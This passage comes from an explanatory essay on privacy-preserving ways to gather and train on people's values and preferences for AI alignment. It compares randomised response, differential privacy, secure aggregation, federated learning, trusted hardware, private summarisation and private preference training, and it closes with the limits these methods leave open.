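For 10,000 people who split evenly, λ is 0.5 and randomised response has a standard error of 1 percentage point, compared with 0.5 points for a direct question. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, randomised response needs four times as many people for the same precision.

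| True share | Error with a direct question | Error with randomised response | People needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 1 point | 4 times as many |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.87 points | 77 times as many |

Estimates are least reliable for rare views. When 1% of people hold a view, the error is nearly as large as the share itself, and a 95% interval would run from below zero to about 2.7%. With 10,000 answers, a developer would learn very little about whether a small minority exists.

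The noise protects those minorities for the same reason. Of the 10,000 people, about 2,550 would say "yes", and only 75 of those 2,550 would hold the view. A thief, a court or a new owner would get a file in which 97% of the people who appear to be dissidents don't hold the view.

Asking more questions quickly weakens this protection. If an app asked the pharmacist the same question 20 times and tossed new coins each time, there would be a 98.6% chance that most of her answers were true. To prevent this, the app would have to toss the coins once and reuse the result. Twenty different questions at ln 3 each have a combined epsilon of 22. To keep the total at ln 3, she would have to answer each question almost at random, and the error for 10,000 people would rise to 18 points. Asking each person only one of the 20 questions would reduce the error to about 4.5 points, with 500 people per question,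 but the collector could no longer see which answers go together.

Participants must also follow the instructions. Someone who doesn't trust the coins, or doesn't want a "yes" beside their name even by chance, may say "no" whatever the coins show. Software can randomise participants' answers for them, but then they have to trust the software.

### Noise at a trusted collector

If people give their true answers to a collector they trust, the collector can add much less noise, because it adds noise once to each total instead of once per person. One person can change a count by at most 1. The standard method adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, in which numbers are less likely the further they are from zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 1.4 people for an epsilon of 1, however many took part.

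With 10,000 participants and an epsilon of ln 3, a trusted collector would add noise of about 1.3 people, while the coin flips in randomised response would add about 87.

The collector will want to publish more than one figure, though. Suppose it publishes 100 yes-or-no counts with a total epsilon of 1. Under simple composition, each count gets an epsilon of 0.01:

√2 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 141 people

Among 80,000 respondents, about as many as Anthropic interviewed, noise of 141 people is 0.18 percentage points, no larger than the ordinary sampling error for a question that splits people evenly. Dividing the results by country doesn't use more of the privacy budget, because each person's answers affect only one country's table. But every country's counts get the same amount of noise. In a country with 100 participants, a true count of 36 might come out as −90 or 210.

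A collector can reduce the noise without increasing the privacy budget. Publishing five counts instead of 100 would bring the noise on each down to about 7 people. The collector can also calculate the total privacy loss more tightly. Simple addition assumes that every release reveals as much as it possibly could, and in the same direction, which hardly ever happens. If the collector uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and accepts a delta of one in a million, standard bounds cut the noise on each of the 100 counts from 141 people to roughly 50, which would still ruin the figures for a country with 100 participants.

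Noise also protects the pharmacist if she withdraws and the collector updates its counts. With an epsilon of 1 for each version, the noise in the difference between the old and new counts has a standard deviation of 2 people, so a fall of one is only weak evidence that she withdrew. However, each new version uses up more of the privacy budget.

The privacy budget is a serious difficulty for a lasting values corpus, because every new result researchers publish from it uses up some of what is left. A collector that allowed an epsilon of 1 each year would reach 30 in 30 years, when the formal guarantee would give no meaningful protection to anyone who had been in the data throughout. An honest collector would have to stop publishing or recruit new people.

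Adding noise to published figures also does not protect the answers stored on the collector's computers. Those answers are safest if the collector never has them in readable form.

### Hiding answers from the collector

Secure aggregation is cryptography that lets a server learn the sum of many people's inputs but no single input. In the simplest version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its answer and the other subtracts it. Suppose Ana and Chloe oppose a law (1), Ben supports it (0), and their phones do arithmetic like a clock that returns to 0 after 999:

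| | Answer | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | +412, +87 | 500 |
| Ben | 0 | −412, +655 | 243 |
| Chloe | 1 | −87, −655 | 259 |

Chloe's figure comes to −741, which is 259 on the clock. The numbers sent add up to 1,002, or 2 on the clock, because the secret numbers cancel out. Each number looks random by itself. Real systems also need a way to finish the sum when a phone loses its connection, so phones usually send one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance.

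The server receives the exact total. If it collects one total with the pharmacist and another without her, it can find her answer by subtraction, even though the encryption worked correctly both times. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals, whereas secure aggregation only controls who can see the inputs.

Combining random noise with encryption removes much of the need for a trusted collector. Suppose 10,000 phones each add a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, before they mask their answers. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 5 people (0.05 × √10,000), far less than randomised response would add. Noise of 0.05 couldn't hide a single answer of 0 or 1, so the protection depends on the encryption and on the other phones being real. If the server controlled the other 9,999, it could subtract their answers and noise and read the last one.

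Federated learning extends the idea from counting to training models. A server sends a model to many phones or organisations. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns only the changes to it, which the server averages. The raw data stay where they are, but the changes can reveal a good deal about them. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from such changes, so a careful designer adds both secure aggregation and noise.

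Researchers are already trying federated learning on people's differing preferences. In *APPA* (2026), each group keeps its raw preference data and the server works only with group-level rewards, which score how well the model suits each group. The server then gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that how the server combines the groups' feedback affects both fairness and overall performance, and that this kind of reweighting improved results for the worst-served groups. Such designs keep a developer from building one worldwide file, but they don't protect a group's members from whoever holds that group's data, which for some countries might be a ministry.

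Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't normally read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, which a participant's phone can check before sending anything. A collector could run the analysis inside the sealed area, add noise, release only the results and delete the interviews. Unlike secure aggregation, this works for long texts as well as sums. But somebody competent has to read the program, and participants must trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has found a way in. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from several of the leading designs with equipment costing less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine.

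| Method | What it hides | From whom | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Each true answer | Everyone, including the collector | The coins or the app |
| Noise at a collector | One person's effect on the results | Readers of the results | The collector and its security |
| Secure aggregation | Each input, but not the total | The server | The app, and that enough other participants are real |
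| Federated learning | The raw data, but not all that the updates reveal | The server | The app, and whoever holds each group's data |
| Protected hardware | The data during the analysis | The computer's owner | The chip, its maker and the program |

### Private summaries of conversations

Counts are easy to protect because one person can change them by only 1. One distinctive conversation can change a written summary completely. To get around this, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system in which the model that writes the summaries never sees a conversation:

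1. A language model sums up each conversation in a sentence, and software turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A differentially private algorithm chooses centres for groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups that seem too small.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise, and keeps the most common.
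5. Another model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

The team tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by an ordinary system, similar to Anthropic's, also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each epsilon below is the sum of the budgets for choosing the keyword list, finding the groups, counting their members and counting their keywords.

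| The team's name for the setting | Total epsilon | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets the odds of a guess about one conversation change by a factor of up to 148, and at that setting the system loses nearly all the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, partly because the private algorithm placed many centres where there were no conversations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but couldn't tell which. A values survey summarised this way could easily leave out minorities.

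Urania's results can be bland. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the question under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model comparing the two systems' summaries still chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time. The team thinks people might notice the missing detail more readily than the model. When the model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

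The evidence that Urania protects people better in practice is mixed. In 200 runs on small synthetic datasets, half of which included one sensitive medical conversation, the team tested whether a detector could tell from the summaries if the conversation was there. It scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the ordinary system, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The difference is small, and the detector was crude. Annamalai and colleagues tried their planted conversations on a version of Urania with an epsilon of 25. Of the illnesses the attacker confidently named, 15 to 51% were right, compared with 100% for the copy of Anthropic's system. When epsilon was 50, the range for Urania rose to 58 to 100%.

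Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not one person. Somebody who has 20 conversations gets a limit 20 times as weak. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, offers a remedy. A trusted collector starts with a fixed list of concepts and gives each text a total weight of at most 1, divided among the concepts it expresses. It then adds up each person's weights and shrinks the result if it exceeds a limit B:

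adjusted weights = weights × B ÷ max(B, sum of the weights)

B is the most that one person can contribute to the totals. If B is 5 and a woman's 40 conversations have a total weight of 40, each weight is cut to an eighth. Because of this limit, the collector knows how much noise will hide any one person's whole contribution. A language model then writes the report from the noisy totals alone, and a program rejects any claim that those totals don't support.

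The list of concepts must come from public data or from people outside the study, since a list drawn from the private texts could reveal private information. Such a list suits a developer who wants to track known disagreements over several years. It would miss values that nobody thought to include, and finding those is often the reason for interviewing people.

### Private training on preferences

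Developers who train a model on people's choices between answers can add noise to protect privacy. The usual method limits how far any one example can change the model and adds noise to every adjustment. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the noise can outweigh what it would have learned from people's choices.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by hiding only which answer a person preferred. Its method, PrivDPO, assumes that the request and both answers are public. A developer could also hide the preference with randomised response, which reverses some choices at random. The chance of a reversal is 1 ÷ (e^ε + 1), so at an epsilon of 1, 27% of the choices would be reversed. But that many false choices distort what the model learns. PrivDPO instead randomly changes the size of each training step,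 and sometimes reverses its direction, in a way that keeps the steps correct on average.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that the user's request needs protection too. One of their examples is a message from a 35-year-old engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease. Hiding which answer the engineer preferred would do little good if the message stayed readable. Their method protects the whole record but adds noise only when training a small reward model. A public model then writes several answers, and the private reward model picks the best. This last step uses none of the privacy budget because it doesn't use the original data.

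Both teams used a public dataset of human choices collected by Anthropic and measured how often a model correctly predicted which of two answers people had preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Study | Method | What it protects | Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Xiao and colleagues | Ordinary training | Nothing | – | 64.8% |
| | PrivDPO | The choice | 1 | 63.6% |
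| | Reversed choices | The choice | 1 | 60.3% |
| | Noise on every adjustment | The whole record | 16 | 55% |
| Cho and Sun | Private reward model | The whole record | 1 | 59.4% |
| | Noise on every adjustment | The whole record | 1 | 51.9% |

The studies used different models, so their results are mainly comparable within each study. Each team's method clearly outperformed standard private training, and PrivDPO came within about a point of training without privacy. It also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters. In a memorisation test at an epsilon of 0.5, ordinary training made an attacker 9.8 points more accurate at guessing the choices in the training data, while PrivDPO gave the attacker almost no advantage. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reported weaker results with a smaller model. Training on noisy choices won 53% of comparisons at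 an epsilon of 0.1 and 61% at 2, compared with 70% for a method without privacy.

More data should narrow such gaps. Cho and Sun prove that, for a simple kind of reward model, doubling the number of comparisons halves the ordinary statistical error and cuts the error due to privacy protections to a quarter. These protections therefore tend to reduce accuracy less for large developers than for small ones, and less for majorities than for minorities.

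These guarantees cover a single comparison, but each person makes many. In OpenAI's public-input study, each participant ranked four answers to as many as 20 prompts. Each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons, so one person could contribute 120. If each comparison has an epsilon of 1, the combined limit is 120, which is too high to protect anyone. A developer could instead use only a few comparisons from each person, but would then have to recruit many more people.

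World Values Survey answers raise the same problem. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* adds noise to a region's summarised answer to each question before training a model on it. Simple randomised response matched training without privacy, but the best result came at an epsilon of 16. By the paper's arithmetic, the noise at an epsilon of 9 would change fewer than one of the 1,500 training answers on average, and a higher epsilon means less noise, so the model's success is hardly surprising. The paper also says that protecting all of one respondent's answers would multiply epsilon by 94, the number of questions.

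A second test gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by protecting privacy. The researchers trained a model to match the spread of opinion in different countries and scored its similarity to the real answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.69, and ordinary training raised this to 0.84. Training with randomised response reached 0.75 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.84 at an epsilon of 5.

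### Publishing invented preferences

A collector might also publish a synthetic dataset. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes a method that sorts real comparisons into five groups of similar preferences and trains a small private reward model for each. A public language model then writes five answers to each of thousands of public requests. For each request, the program picks a group at random, with probability proportional to its size, and records that group's favourite and least favourite answers as a new comparison.

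Anyone can reuse the synthetic comparisons for any model without using more of the privacy budget, and they contain none of the participants' words. At an epsilon of 2, a model trained on them beat the answers people had preferred in 56% of contests judged by GPT-4o, compared with 37% for a model trained privately on the real comparisons.

Ordinary training on the real data, without privacy protection, won only 39%, so privacy can't explain an improvement over that. Much of the gain came from using a better language model to write the answers than whatever had produced the originals. With a weaker model, the synthetic data sometimes did worse than private training on the real data. Gao and Yang report that their method stayed ahead when every method used the same model or the same requests, but the headline figures don't measure the effect of the privacy method alone.

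For values research, the method preserves some disagreement because each group has its own reward model. But five groups are very few to represent the world's moral views, and each guarantee again covers only one comparison.

### What remains possible

Differential privacy limits what the results reveal because of one person's participation, but it deliberately allows true conclusions about groups. If a survey finds that 80% of small-town pharmacists oppose the abortion law, the ministry will suspect any given one of opposing it, whether or not she took part. The noise added to the results doesn't hide a whole congregation's dissent either. If 60 members take the interview and oppose the government, they add 60 to the count of opponents, and noise of 1.4 people is too small to hide that. Hiding all 60 with an epsilon of 1 would take noise of about 85 people, which would prevent anyone from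 learning anything about groups of that size.

A dishonest collector can leave out the noise. Nobody can tell from one published figure whether it includes noise, and a company that promises to delete the true answers might keep a copy. Randomised response with real coins avoids both problems, and open code or protected hardware reduces them. Outside auditors can also add invented participants to a system and check whether those participants' answers show up in the results.

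Governments can order an honest collector to change its software. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write a program that would disable an iPhone's defences against passcode guessing. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A government that couldn't read the pharmacist's masked answers might demand an update that sent them unmasked. If every phone ran only programs on a public list, the collector couldn't secretly send her a special version. But a government could still order a change for everybody, or block the survey until the collector gave in.

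Fake and duplicate participants are harder to catch when nobody can see individual answers. With secure aggregation, a phone that sent 1,000 instead of 1 would distort the total without anyone noticing, unless it had to prove cryptographically that its answer was within the allowed range. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is sincere or that the person hasn't already taken part.

Randomised response makes fraud more effective. Suppose 40% of 10,000 people oppose a law, and a campaign replaces 500 of the 10,000 with accounts that always say "yes". An ordinary survey would show 43% opposed, but randomised response would show 45.5%, because its formula doubles the effect of every extra "yes". The collector must check people's identities to keep such accounts out, which creates a list of participants. Cryptographers can separate this check from the survey by giving each person one anonymous,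 single-use token. Someone still has to decide who gets a token, and in many countries only the government has a reliable list of the population.
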